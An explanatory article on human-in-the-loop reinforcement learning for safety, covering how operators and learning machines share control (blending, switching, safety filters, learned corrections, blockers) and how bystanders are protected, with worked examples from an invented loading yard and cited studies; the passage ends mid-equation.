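# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for safety: sharing control between operators and learning machines, and protecting bystanders

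## What do the operator, the learning machine and the bystander each do?

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error with a person's help. The person acts, corrects the machine or gives it feedback, either while it learns or once it is at work. The approach could be used in cars with driver assistance, powered wheelchairs, surgical robots and industrial arms, all of which can hurt both their users and other people. An operator controls or supervises the machine and can change what it does. A bystander has no part in the machine's task and no control over it, but is close enough for the machine to hit.

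In an invented example, an electric vehicle carries pallets across a yard between a warehouse and a row of loading bays. Its operator sits in an office with camera views of the yard, a steering lever and a stop button. Lorry drivers, cleaners and visitors cross the same yard on foot. The vehicle's software learns, trip by trip, to deliver loads faster. All the figures for the yard below are also invented.

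### How the vehicle learns

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The *state* is the software's description of the situation: the vehicle's position and speed, the weight of the load, and the positions of the people its sensors have detected. It leaves out anyone the sensors have missed, such as a man behind a parked trailer in the yard. An *action* is a steering angle together with a throttle or brake setting. The *reward* is a number given after each action to score it. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the machine uses to choose an action in each state.

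The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle that most reinforcement learning algorithms share. The software observes the state, applies an action, then observes the next state and the reward. It repeats this many times and adjusts the policy towards actions that turned out well.

"Turned out well" refers to the long run, and for that the field uses a further quantity, *value*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the methods, defines the value of a state *s* under a policy π as

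$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol 𝔼 means that the sum is averaged over all possible random outcomes. A state can have a high value even when its immediate reward is low. For example, a vehicle that waits ten seconds for a forklift to pass receives no reward during that time, but the waiting state may have a high value because the lane will then be clear.

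Suppose the designers of the yard vehicle give it −1 for every second, +100 for a delivery and −1,000 for hitting a person, and set γ to 1 to keep the sums simple. The direct route takes 20 seconds and crosses a footpath, while a detour takes 40 seconds and meets nobody. A trip without a collision is then worth 80 by the direct route and 60 by the detour. If a collision happens ten seconds into the direct route and ends the trip, that trip is worth −1,010. With a collision probability of *p*, the direct route has a value of 80 − 1,090*p*, which stays above 60 until *p* reaches about 1.8%. A policy that maximized value perfectly would therefore take the direct route to save 20 seconds, even if it hit somebody on one trip in 55. A penalty of 100,000 would lower the break-even point to about one trip in 5,000, but no finite penalty would lower it to zero.

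Leaving the penalty out is worse. *SLAC* (2025), which presents a method for training real robots after practice in simulation, points out that the plain learning objective does not account for safety. The method adds penalties for large actions, abrupt changes of action, collisions and excessive force on the robot. These penalties are sensible, but they show how much a designer has to anticipate. In the yard, a vehicle trained with those four penalties could pass a hand's breadth from a pedestrian at a steady speed without incurring any of them.

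### Why trial and error is dangerous near people

A penalty also teaches only after the event. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made this argument in *Trial without Error* about "model-free" learners, which do not use a model of the world to predict the results of their actions. Without prior knowledge, such a learner avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received the bad reward. The researchers call an action catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even on the first day. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must not hit pedestrians.

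Learners make many errors. In each of the three Atari video games that Saunders and colleagues used, a learner without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes. In Pong, the ordinary reward did nothing to discourage the outcome they had labelled a catastrophe. In the other two games it did, but the learner never became good enough to avoid it. More recently, *SafeExplorer* (2026) added a recovery controller to catch a simulated robot before it falls. Even with a controller whose catch rate was 97%, the robot fell 9,634 times on average during training, give or take 2,647. These falls harmed no one because they happened in a simulator, but the same number in a loading yard would be unacceptable.

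This is why the usual advice is to begin in simulation. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) recommends this for any test of a failure that could injure someone, and recommends harmless substitutes, explicit stopping procedures and an independent means of emergency intervention once physical tests start. In a simulator, the yard vehicle could probably learn most of what there is to know about braking with a heavy load. People on foot are harder to simulate. Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate humans accurately for many tasks, since people change their behaviour in response to the machine, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

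### Five roles around one robot

The people in the yard relate to the vehicle in quite different ways. Jean Scholtz, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, developed a scheme for classifying such relations in the early 2000s. At the time, robotics experts were still designing most robot interfaces for other robotics experts, as she observed in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (Scholtz, 2003). She started with supervisor, operator and peer, then split two of these roles to make five. The table applies the short definitions in *Human-Robot Interaction* (Scholtz and Bahrami, 2003) to the invented yard.

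| Role | What the person does | In the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Oversees a number of robots; when one needs help, assists it or assigns an operator | Watches four vehicles on a screen |
| Operator | Works "inside" the robot: sets waypoints, drives it remotely, reprograms it if need be | Steers a vehicle round a burst pallet |
| Mechanic | Deals with hardware and sensor problems and checks that the repair worked | Realigns a laser scanner |
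| Teammate | Works with the robot on a common task | Loads the pallets |
| Bystander | Shares the space for a while, without training | Walks from a lorry to the washroom |

A coarser division of roles is often enough for questions of safety. "Operator" can cover everyone who controls or supervises the machine and can change what it does, including both Scholtz's supervisor and her operator. Bystanders always need their own category. A person's role can also change over time. For example, the loader becomes a bystander when walking home across the yard at the end of a shift.

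The operator is trained and has controls and a display. In *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems*, Scholtz (2002) expected supervisors, operators and mechanics to have a special display of what the robot is doing, and was certain that bystanders would not. A bystander can sometimes make the vehicle brake by stepping in front of it, but this is hardly control, since it works only if the sensors detect the person and the software responds correctly.

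Without a display, the bystander has to guess what the machine will do from its appearance and what it did last time. Scholtz and Bahrami tried to measure how good such guesses are, using a Sony AIBO robot dog and 20 undergraduates. The dog responded to voice commands, buttons and a pink ball held before its camera. When asked beforehand how one might interact with it, two students named all three ways and three named none. The students then played with the dog for ten minutes. For half of them, the dog's responses were partly random, and these students were reluctant to say that they were. A number of participants blamed themselves for not understanding the dog, and many found it hard to tell when a behaviour had ended. The study was a trial of a method, with five people to a group and a harmless toy, so it cannot give an error rate for pedestrians. If anything, the students had an advantage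 over real bystanders, because someone crossing a yard does not get ten minutes to experiment with the vehicle first.

A learning machine poses a difficulty that the robot dog did not, because it is designed to change. Scholtz had already noted that a robot's capabilities can change over time. A driver who has seen the vehicle give way at the footpath every morning for a month may find that it no longer does so under a new policy.

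Bystanders also have no say in this trade-off. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) uses the economists' term *negative externality* for such cases, meaning a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Its example is a self-driving car whose software gives too much weight to its passengers and so shifts risk onto pedestrians. In the yard, the company gains the twenty seconds while the person on the footpath bears the 1.8% risk.

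### What each side contributes

The case for keeping a person in the loop is that the operator and the machine are good at different things. The operator knows what the job is for. She knows that the pallet for bay 7 holds medicines and that the one behind it can wait, that the cones by the gate mark wet concrete, and that the children near the fence are on a school visit and may run. The vehicle's state may include none of this. She can also recognize that a situation is odd without having met it before. According to Rahwan, the person in the loop both spots and corrects misbehaviour and is accountable when the system causes harm. Accountability prevents collisions only to the extent that it makes people careful.

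The vehicle's software contributes speed and consistency. At any hour, it can measure the distance to every detected person many times a second and calculate the stopping distance for the load on board. The operator cannot match that from an office. If one second passes between a pedestrian stepping out and the operator's command reaching the brakes, a vehicle at 15 km/h has already covered about four metres. For this reason, Saunders and colleagues rule out human intervention as a safeguard for inherently fast tasks.

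Whether an operator and a learning machine do better together than either does alone depends on the quality of the operator's help. In *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025) report that human input sped up training and improved performance in a simulated task where friendly drones defend an area against hostile ones. They also warn that human feedback varies with mood, motivation and personal bias, that bad advice misleads the learner, and that too much or too little advice can do harm. For example, an operator who habitually brakes at shadows would teach the yard vehicle to do the same.

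### Helping a machine learn, and working with one that has learned

A person can be in the loop at two quite different times, and it is easy to confuse them.

During training, the operator's help changes the policy. Arabneydi and colleagues distinguish three forms of help: a reward for what the machine did, an action in place of the machine's own, and a demonstration for it to imitate. Their algorithm stores the steps where the human acted separately from those where the software acted, and trains on samples from both. When the operator of the yard vehicle brakes for a cyclist during training, the vehicle stops, and the policy later shifts slightly towards stopping for cyclists. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the arrangement in general terms, as a program between the learner and the world through which the person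 can alter the states the learner observes, the actions that reach the world, or the rewards that come back. One version keeps the learner in a simulator until the person judges it ready for the real environment.

Liu et al. (2026) write in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that human takeovers and corrections considerably speed up learning on real robots, but that the need for constant vigilance limits how long and how widely anyone can train them this way. They have a reason to stress this limit, since they propose a system that does without such help. Still, Abel and colleagues ran into the same problem and used computer programs in place of people in their experiments.

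*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that training a language model on human ratings belongs to the same broad family. In that training, however, people judge text the model has produced rather than share control of a moving machine.

Once the policy stops learning, the operator's help changes only the vehicle's immediate motion. If she brakes for a cyclist, the vehicle stops, but it will approach the next cyclist exactly as before. Her work also changes. During learning she expects bad actions all day, but with a finished policy she has to stay ready for actions that may come only once a month.

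The distinction matters most when someone quotes a safety record. If a vehicle goes a week without collisions but its operator intervened thirty times, the record is evidence about the operator and the vehicle together, and may be poor evidence about the policy. For this reason, *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* asks researchers to report outside intervention as a rescue and not to credit the robot with preventing the harm.

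In practice the boundary between the phases is becoming less clear. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a move away from collecting data once and then training, towards a short cycle in which robots work, engineers evaluate the results and the policy changes again. It also calls for traceable versions of each model. After an accident in the yard, for example, investigators would first need to know which policy was driving.

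### Supervising a machine and sharing control with it

Once the policy is finished, the operator can still work in more than one way. The older way is supervisory control. Rahwan quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which human operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" while the computer runs the control loop. For example, the operator selects bay 7 and watches as the vehicle drives there. Scholtz compares the supervisor to a coach teaching a student to drive. The coach can pay less attention as the student improves, and gives guidance only when a problem seems possible. Because the supervisor does not steer, one person can look after several machines, which *Physical AI* describes as a way to spread scarce human effort over many robots.

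In shared control, the operator's command and the machine's command together determine the action. For example, the operator may push the lever left to cut a corner while the software, which has detected a pair of legs beneath a trailer, commands a wider turn and a lower speed. One operator can hardly share control of four vehicles at once. A single trip may use supervisory control across the empty part of the yard and shared control near the bays. For shared control, the designers need an arbitration rule, which determines how much weight each command gets or which one the vehicle carries out.

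## How can an operator and a learning machine share control?

Suppose a pallet has fallen into the yard vehicle's lane. The operator steers 20° left to go round it, while the policy commands 20° right. Either route would clear the pallet, but the arbitration rule has to turn the two commands into one. It can average them, pick one, add a learned correction to the operator's command, or leave that command unchanged unless it is dangerous.

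### Blending

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

$$u = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\,m$$

Here *h* is the operator's command, *m* is the machine's, and *u* is the command that reaches the wheels. The weight α ranges from 0, where the machine drives alone, to 1, where the operator does. If left counts as negative, equal weights give 0.5 × (−20°) + 0.5 × 20° = 0°, so the vehicle drives straight into the pallet.

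Unequal weights can still cause a collision. With α = 0.7, the vehicle turns 8° left. If it must turn at least 15° to clear the pallet, every weight between 0.125 and 0.875 makes it hit the pallet. Both commands were safe, but their weighted average falls in the unsafe range between them. If the operator and the machine both want to pass on the left, for example at 16° and 20°, any weight is safe.

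Blending therefore works when operator and machine already agree on the route. Many systems try to reach that agreement by inferring the operator's goal from her commands. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) points out that such systems tend to need some combination of a model of how the machine moves, a list of possible goals and a model of how the operator acts for each goal. A list of goals for the yard might include every loading bay, but it probably wouldn't include going around a pallet that fell off a minute ago.

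### Switching

With switching, the vehicle follows one command in full and ignores the other. Either command steers it clear of the pallet, as long as the vehicle keeps following that command. If control switches between the two several times a second, the vehicle steers left, right and left again, and ends up about where blending would have put it.

A designer also has to decide what triggers the switch. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) used danger as the trigger. Their software shared control of a simulated lunar lander with a human player. It used a model of the lander's motion, learned from data, to compute commands that would keep the lander upright and away from obstacles. It had no information about where the player wanted to go, so on its own it would just have kept the lander hovering.

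At each moment the software did one of three things:

- If the lander was closer to an obstacle than a fixed distance, the software replaced the player's command with its own.
- Otherwise, it multiplied the two commands component by component and added the results. If the sum was zero or more, the commands did not pull in opposite directions, and the player's command went through.
- If the sum was negative, it sent a command of zero, which turned the engines off.

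With the fallen pallet, this rule would first cancel the operator's steering, because −20 × 20 is negative. The vehicle would continue straight until it was close enough for the software to take over and steer 20° right. Whether it then cleared the pallet would depend on the distance the designer had chosen.

The rule made flying the lander safer but slower. Twenty participants flew ten trials with assistance and ten without it in each of three environments. They completed 96.0% of the trials safely with assistance and 38.5% without. The hardest environment had a narrow passage between two obstacles, and none of the participants who first tried it without assistance got through. With assistance, successful trials in the open environment took 27.0 seconds on average instead of 15.5, and the lander's final speed was about a third as high.

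### Carrying out the nearest acceptable action

Reddy and colleagues wanted a rule that would depart from the operator's command only when following it would hurt performance too much, because people steer by watching what their commands do. If a machine keeps ignoring those commands, people lose that feedback and their commands get worse.

Their learning assistant, which they call the copilot, estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the long-run reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. It subtracts the estimate for the worst available action from all the others, so that the worst action has a shifted value *Q*′ of zero. Let *a*\* be the best action and τ the tolerance, a number from 0 to 1. An action is then acceptable if

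$$Q'(s,a) \;\ge\; (1-\tau)\,Q'(s,a^*)$$

Among the acceptable actions, the copilot carries out the one nearest to the operator's.

Suppose the shifted values are 0 for left, 4 for straight and 8 for right, and the operator chooses left. With a tolerance of 0, an action needs a value of 8, so the vehicle goes right. With a tolerance of 0.5, an action needs a value of at least 4. Straight and right both pass, and the vehicle goes straight because straight is nearer to left. With a tolerance of 1, every action passes, so the vehicle goes left. This example assumes that straight lies between left and right. Reddy and colleagues instead measured nearness by counting how many parts of the two commands matched, which makes straight and right equally unlike left.

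The tolerance is not a safety setting, though it is easy to mistake it for one. With the yard vehicle's rewards, a clear run by the direct route is worth 80 and a certain collision is worth −1,010. Suppose these are the best and worst options available. An action with a collision probability of *p* is worth 80 − 1,090*p*, which becomes 1,090(1 − *p*) after the shift, so the rule accepts it whenever *p* is no greater than τ. At the tolerance of 0.6 that the researchers used with human players, an operator could insist on a command with a 60% chance of hitting someone. Raising the penalty for a collision would not help, because the rule depends only on where an action's value lies between the worst and the best.

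The researchers tested the copilot in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. The copilot had no direct information about where the flags were, but it received the player's command as an additional input, so it could learn to infer the landing site. Its reward penalized speed and tilt throughout, with a large bonus for landing at the right place and a large penalty for crashing.

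Three computer programs first stood in for human players. The laggy pilot repeated its previous action 85% of the time but otherwise flew well. The noisy pilot acted at random 30% of the time but otherwise flew well. The sensor pilot fired a side thruster to move towards the landing site but ignored gravity.

| Simulated pilot | Landed alone | Landed with copilot | Crashed alone | Crashed with copilot |
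|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 28.7% | 75% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24.0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| Sensor | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

The copilot alone landed at the site in 2.6% of games and crashed in 15.6%. In most games it did neither, because it had no information about where to go. The best tolerance was 0 for the sensor pilot, whose commands were useful only as hints, and about 0.5 for the other two pilots.

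Twelve people then played 30 games with the copilot and 30 without, in a version with sturdier landing legs because the original was too hard for them. All twelve landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot. Some found the copilot inconsistent and thought it steadied the craft too much, which slowed the descent.

In the last test, four people each flew a real drone 20 times with the copilot and 20 times without. They had to land the drone on a pad with its camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair. Again, they did better with the copilot. However, the tolerance was 0 while a person pressed no key and 1 otherwise. A tolerance of 1 accepts every command, so control in effect switched between pilot and copilot, and the test provides little evidence about tolerances between 0 and 1.

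In both the game and the drone task, people assisted by the copilot succeeded more often than the copilot did alone, but they also crashed more often. A copilot that does not know the goal can avoid crashing by making little attempt to reach it. When it follows a person's input to get to the goal, it also carries out some of that person's mistakes.

### Adding a learned correction

The two studies of the lander differ in what the machine wants. The copilot had a stake in where the craft landed, whereas the safety software only wanted it to stay upright and clear of obstacles. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, also left the goal to the operator, but their software never replaced her command. It added something to it:

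$$u = h + c$$

The policy produces the correction *c* from the state and the operator's command. Training minimizes the average size of the correction while keeping the expected reward for general good behaviour above a set threshold. In the experiments, good behaviour mainly meant not crashing or flying out of bounds. The researchers penalized the size of the correction because a policy could otherwise meet the threshold by cancelling every command and keeping the vehicle still.

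This arrangement works well for the pallet. The operator steers 20° left, which is safe, so the ideal correction is zero. If she steers only 12° left and the vehicle needs 15°, the ideal correction is another 3° left. The policy has no route of its own, so it doesn't conflict with the operator over which way to go. However, the threshold applies to the average over many runs, so a policy can meet it in training and still fail to correct a particular dangerous command.

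Sixteen people tried the method in Lunar Lander and in a variant where they had to fly to a floating target. They also tried a placebo that changed nothing, without knowing which was which. With the real assistant, they landed successfully 90% of the time on average, and each did significantly better than with the placebo. Results were weaker on a harder task with a simulated drone, where 11 of 16 participants crashed significantly less often and 7 reached the target significantly more often. Participants often complained that the assistant kept overriding their commands to hold the drone steady, until time ran out.

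*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2022) addressed that complaint by limiting how often the machine may override the operator. One version allows the machine a fixed number of overrides per run, after which the operator's commands always go through. The other penalizes the machine for every override, and can adjust the penalty automatically until overrides occur at a chosen rate. In Lunar Lander and Super Mario Bros., both versions earned more reward with fewer overrides than the tolerance rule of Reddy and colleagues. These experiments used only simulated operators.

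A budget makes sense in a game, where the worst outcome is a lost life. In the yard, a budget of 20 overrides would leave the operator without protection at the twenty-first dangerous command. A penalty avoids this abrupt cut-off, but it still trades the operator's convenience against the harm of a collision, as the reward for speed traded speed against it.

### Filtering out dangerous commands

A safety filter checks all commands and changes only those that would lead to danger. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), Oh, Lidard and colleagues describe a filter they built for motor racing, where drivers want to go as close to the limit as they can. They tested it with far more people than earlier studies had used.

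The filter depends on a different kind of value from the one in ordinary reinforcement learning. Let *g*(*x*) be the car's margin in state *x*, meaning its distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest other car, whichever is smaller. The margin turns negative once the car has left the track or touched another car. If *f*(*x*, *u*) is the state that follows command *u*, the safety value is

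$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u} V\big(f(x,u)\big) \Big\}$$

This is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it does everything right. A negative value means that the car can no longer avoid a failure. Because the value is a minimum, nothing that happens later can make up for a collision. The yard vehicle's value was a sum, so 20 saved seconds could offset an occasional collision.

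The filter then solves a small problem at every step. Of all possible commands, it chooses the one closest to the driver's command *h* that does not use up the margin too quickly:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert h-u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(x,u)\ge \gamma V(x)$$

*Q*(*x*, *u*) is the safety value if the car carries out *u* now and does everything right afterwards. The constant γ is a design setting between 0 and 1, different from the discount factor, and the researchers set it to 0.7. If *V* is 2 metres, the filter requires a command that preserves at least 1.4 metres. A driver's command that would preserve 1.6 metres goes through unchanged, but if it would preserve only 0.5, the filter substitutes the nearest command that preserves 1.4. At the next step the requirement is 70% of whatever remains, so the margin can shrink but never reach zero. It can shrink quickly, though,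 because the system makes 30 decisions a second, so 2 metres could become about 6 centimetres in a third of a second.

All this holds only if *V* and *Q* are accurate, and both are estimated by a neural network. The network trained for more than three weeks in Assetto Corsa, a detailed racing simulator whose physics the software could not inspect. When the researchers let the filter search all possible commands, the estimates were too inaccurate and safety was unsatisfactory. They had also trained a fallback policy that drives as safely as it can. To compensate for the errors, they had the filter try 2,000 commands on the straight line between the driver's command and the fallback policy's.

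This is the blending formula again, with α reset at every step to the largest value that passes the safety check. The check prevents the collision that a fixed α caused, but searching along a line can miss better actions. Suppose the yard operator steers only 5° left, which would hit the pallet, and the fallback policy's action is 20° right. The filter moves along the line from 5° left through straight ahead until it reaches 15° right. It never checks 15° left, which would also avoid the pallet and is closer to what she wanted.

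In the study, 83 people drove at a simulated Silverstone circuit with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone drove alone for five minutes, then for ten minutes under one of three conditions, then alone for another five. In the middle session, 29 had the new filter, 25 had no assistance, and 29 had an older "last-resort" filter. The last-resort filter is a form of switching: it leaves the driver's command untouched until the safety value falls to zero, then hands the car entirely to the fallback policy. Participants knew only that they might receive assistance.

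Drivers with the new filter had significantly fewer failures per minute and left the track significantly less often than drivers without a filter. Collisions with the other car did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Oh and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they did not train the filter against an opponent that tried to cause collisions. They chose not to because a filter that guards against every nearby car swerving into the driver's would make overtaking impossible.

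The new filter was not significantly safer than the last-resort filter. It changed the driver's command for more of the session, 30.3% against 19.7%, but its changes were smaller, averaging 0.184 against 0.305, where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. Drivers with the new filter felt significantly more in control, found the ride smoother and were more satisfied. They preferred the filter that changed their commands more often, which is a problem for the idea of a budget on overrides. The size of a change may matter more to people than how often changes occur.

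Such preferences can affect safety indirectly, because a filter protects no one once its operator switches it off. Oh and colleagues mention lane-keeping systems that reduce lane departures but bounce the car between the lane markings, so some drivers turn them off.

The result may not carry over to real vehicles, because the drivers felt no motion, the weather was perfect, and the filter was trained on the same circuit with the same car. The filter also protects only against the hazards its margin includes, which here were the track edge and the nearest car, so it would not have responded to a marshal standing beside the track.

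### Operators who take the policy somewhere new

Some machines avoid conflict over steering by having the operator and the policy control different parts of the motion. For example, the yard operator might steer while the policy sets the speed. The machine then doesn't have to average their commands, but a less obvious problem remains.

When an operator steers and a policy controls the speed, the operator's steering affects which states the policy encounters. Suppose the policy also did the steering during training and swung wide at every corner, so it learned only what speed suits a gap of three metres. If the operator then cuts a corner half a metre from a wall, the policy is in a state that its training hardly covered, and its choice of speed is unreliable. This happens even though the operator's steering is reasonable, because she drives differently from the policy.

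The same thing can happen under any arrangement. A blended command leads to states that neither side would have reached alone. The tolerance rule and the racing filter both rank commands using learned estimates, which are least reliable in unfamiliar states, perhaps just when an operator has made an unusual mistake. Researchers in imitation learning call the mismatch between the states in training and those in use "covariate shift".

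Broad and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a neural network to imitate their participants' flights. The network had learned from successful flights, all flown with the safety software on, but it could not avoid the obstacles by itself in the environment with the narrow passage. When the researchers switched the software on for the network too, the lander stayed close to states familiar from training and got through.

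Experiments in which Reddy and colleagues paired copilots with simulated pilots other than the ones they had trained with give an idea of how large the effect can be. The sensor pilot landed in 46% of games with the copilot trained with it, but in only 10% and 0% with copilots trained with the noisy and laggy pilots. The sensor pilot used its commands to point at the landing site, while the others tried to fly the craft, which may be why copilots trained with them made so little use of its commands. The reverse mismatch did no such harm. With the copilot trained with the sensor pilot, the laggy and noisy pilots landed in 31% and 23% of games, the same rates as with the copilot trained with the laggy pilot.

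Schaff and Walter trained their simulated pilots on recordings of people, nine for the lander and fourteen for the drone. In Lunar Lander these pilots crashed in 99.6% of games, but they made human-like mistakes, and an assistant trained with them cut their crash rate to 1.5%. The same pilots crashed in 48.1% of games with an assistant trained with a noisy expert, and in 98.8% with one trained with a laggy expert. Schaff and Walter conclude that the training pilot has to be similar enough to the pilots the assistant will later help, which is hard to arrange because people also adapt to their assistant.

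Instead of modelling drivers, Oh and colleagues deliberately put the car into dangerous states during training, with either random commands or the most dangerous command they could find. For part of the training they also held the throttle wide open, because people often brake too late for corners. A filter trained on all sorts of bad commands needs fewer assumptions about who will drive, but three weeks is a long time to train for one car on one circuit.

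### From simulated to real operators in surgical control

Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, tested whether policies trained with simulated operators also work with real ones. In haptic shared control, the operator and robot both push on the same instrument, and the operator can feel forces through the controls. The instrument moves according to the sum of the two forces. This sum is twice what equal-weight blending would give, and it can fail in the same way.

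The task was a simplified version of moving a surgical tool into position before it touches any tissue. In simulation, the operator and robot had to guide the tip of a tool along a straight path, around a rigid ball with a radius of 5 centimetres, and back onto the path. A trial lasted up to 20 seconds, and touching the ball did not end it.

The researchers trained the robot with two kinds of simulated partner. The fixed partner behaved like a spring with a damper, pulling the tool towards a point that moved along the path. The learned partner was a second policy trained alongside the robot's, so that each could adapt to the other.

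They combined each partner with three learning methods, which gave six conditions. Two of the methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO, subtract penalties from the reward when the tool comes too close or collides. The third, the epigraph method, handles safety separately from the reward. It estimates both the worst future violation of the safety distance and how poorly the task will be done, and training reduces whichever is currently the larger problem. While the predicted violation is larger, moving faster or more neatly does not improve the training objective.

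In simulation with the ball, all six conditions had a collision rate of zero. The epigraph method tended to take a wide detour. With the learned partner, it stayed within a centimetre of the planned path only 3% of the time, compared with 61% for rMAPPO. The detour helped when the researchers replaced the ball with a cube in a slightly different place, without retraining. The rMAPPO policies then collided in 1.1% of steps, while the epigraph policies never collided.

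Two real operators then replaced the simulated partners. They moved a pen-like device, and software converted its movements into forces on the simulated tool. Each operator completed five trials with one policy from each condition, for 60 trials in all. The last column of the table shows how often the two sides' forces opposed each other, as a share of the time both were pushing.

| Learning method | Partner in training | Trials completed, of 10 | Steps in collision | Forces opposed |
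|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Fixed | 10 | 1.9% | 59% |
| MADDPG | Learned | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| rMAPPO | Fixed | 10 | 2.1% | 69% |
| rMAPPO | Learned | 7 | 0.4% | 99.7% |
| Epigraph | Fixed | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Epigraph | Learned | 10 | 0 | 94% |

With real operators, collisions were a bigger problem than unfinished tasks. The policies trained with a learned partner usually reached the goal, although in simulation they had always run out of time just short of it. But three of the six policies hit the ball, which none had done in simulation. Two of those three had trained with the fixed partner and completed every trial, so a perfect completion rate did not mean that a policy was safe.

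Cooperation suffered most with the learned partner. A robot that trains with another policy can learn behavior that suits only that policy and that a surgeon does not share. With the rMAPPO policy from this condition, about 86% of the two sides' combined effort cancelled out, so only the small difference between their pushes moved the tool. If an operator relaxed her hand for a moment, the robot's whole push would act on the tool. In the simulation, that push was at most 0.04 newtons in each direction, about the weight of four paper clips.

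Zhang and colleagues present the test with operators only as evidence of feasibility. The two operators had also supplied the movements used to calibrate the device, nobody measured the force of their hands directly, and the only obstacle was a ball. For MADDPG and rMAPPO with the fixed partner, the collision figures varied so much between trials that a few bad trials probably account for most of the total. The epigraph policies had no collisions in 20 trials, which is encouraging, but a system that collided in one trial out of eight on average would still have about a 7% chance of the same result.

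## How can an operator keep the machine safe while it learns?

The surgical policies learned in simulation and were used with real operators only afterwards. If a machine has to learn in the real world, its operator can watch every action the policy chooses and stop the dangerous ones before they take effect. In the yard, this would protect people on foot only while the operator was watching, and a policy may need millions of actions to learn its job. Researchers have therefore tried to use each intervention to train the software to avoid later accidents, as well as to prevent the immediate one.

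### Blocking dangerous actions

Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2017 with their three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and saw each of the learner's actions before it took effect. If the action looked catastrophic, the person blocked it and sent a safe one to the game instead, and the learner received a penalty. The software recorded every situation, the action the learner chose and whether the person blocked it.

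A neural network, the Blocker, then learned from these records to imitate the person's decisions. Once it did well on records held back from its training, it replaced the person and checked the learner's actions at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set it to block an action when in doubt, since blocking a harmless action does much less harm than missing a catastrophic one.

The catastrophes were simple: letting the paddle come close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. With the Blocker in place, the learners in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes and still played well. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000 but did not eliminate them.

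The Pong Blocker also worked for learners it had not been trained with, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. A company could therefore, at least in principle, train one blocker and keep using it after replacing the policy.

The blocker would have to stay on, though. Saunders and colleagues let some learners continue with penalties but no blocking, and these never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that keeps learning loses something it learned earlier. Even a learner that had mastered the game attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. When the researchers froze its learning, the rate fell to about once in 330 games, and to zero if the learner also always chose its most probable action. A yard vehicle that met no cyclists all winter might likewise forget how to act around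 them.

### What the operator's time costs

The human labour needed is the time per judgement multiplied by the number of situations judged. Saunders and colleagues split the second factor in two:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here *t* is the time a person takes to make one judgement, and *N* is the number of dangerous examples the Blocker needs. The ratio ρ is the number of situations the person judges for each dangerous one. In Pong, the total judging time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours.

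That took little human time because the beginner kept trying the forbidden action. Once the learner had mostly given it up, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the training had started with such a learner, teaching the Blocker one very simple rule would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or some 330 eight-hour shifts. Even if each judgement took only a tenth of a second, the least time a person needs, the watching would take two weeks.

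So the better a policy becomes, the longer it takes to collect examples of its mistakes. If the yard vehicle did something dangerous once a shift, collecting 120 examples would take 120 shifts, but at once a month it would take ten years.

Saunders and colleagues suggested several remedies. The learner could seek out dangers early, which lowers ρ. The system could call the person only when the learner approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region. The learner could also learn more from each example, which is possible with methods that record what the operator does after a takeover.

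### Turning takeovers into training data

When the yard operator takes the wheel to avoid a cyclist, she shows that the policy's action was wrong and what she would do instead. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, built a method, HACO, that learns from these two pieces of information and uses no reward.

As in the blending formula, *m* is the machine's action, *h* the operator's and *u* the one carried out. The indicator *I* is 1 during a takeover, when *u* is *h*, and 0 the rest of the time, when *u* is *m*. HACO learns a substitute value *Q*, and each update tries to make this quantity smaller:

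$$\big(y-Q(s,u)\big)^2 \;+\; I\,\big(Q(s,m)-Q(s,h)\big)$$

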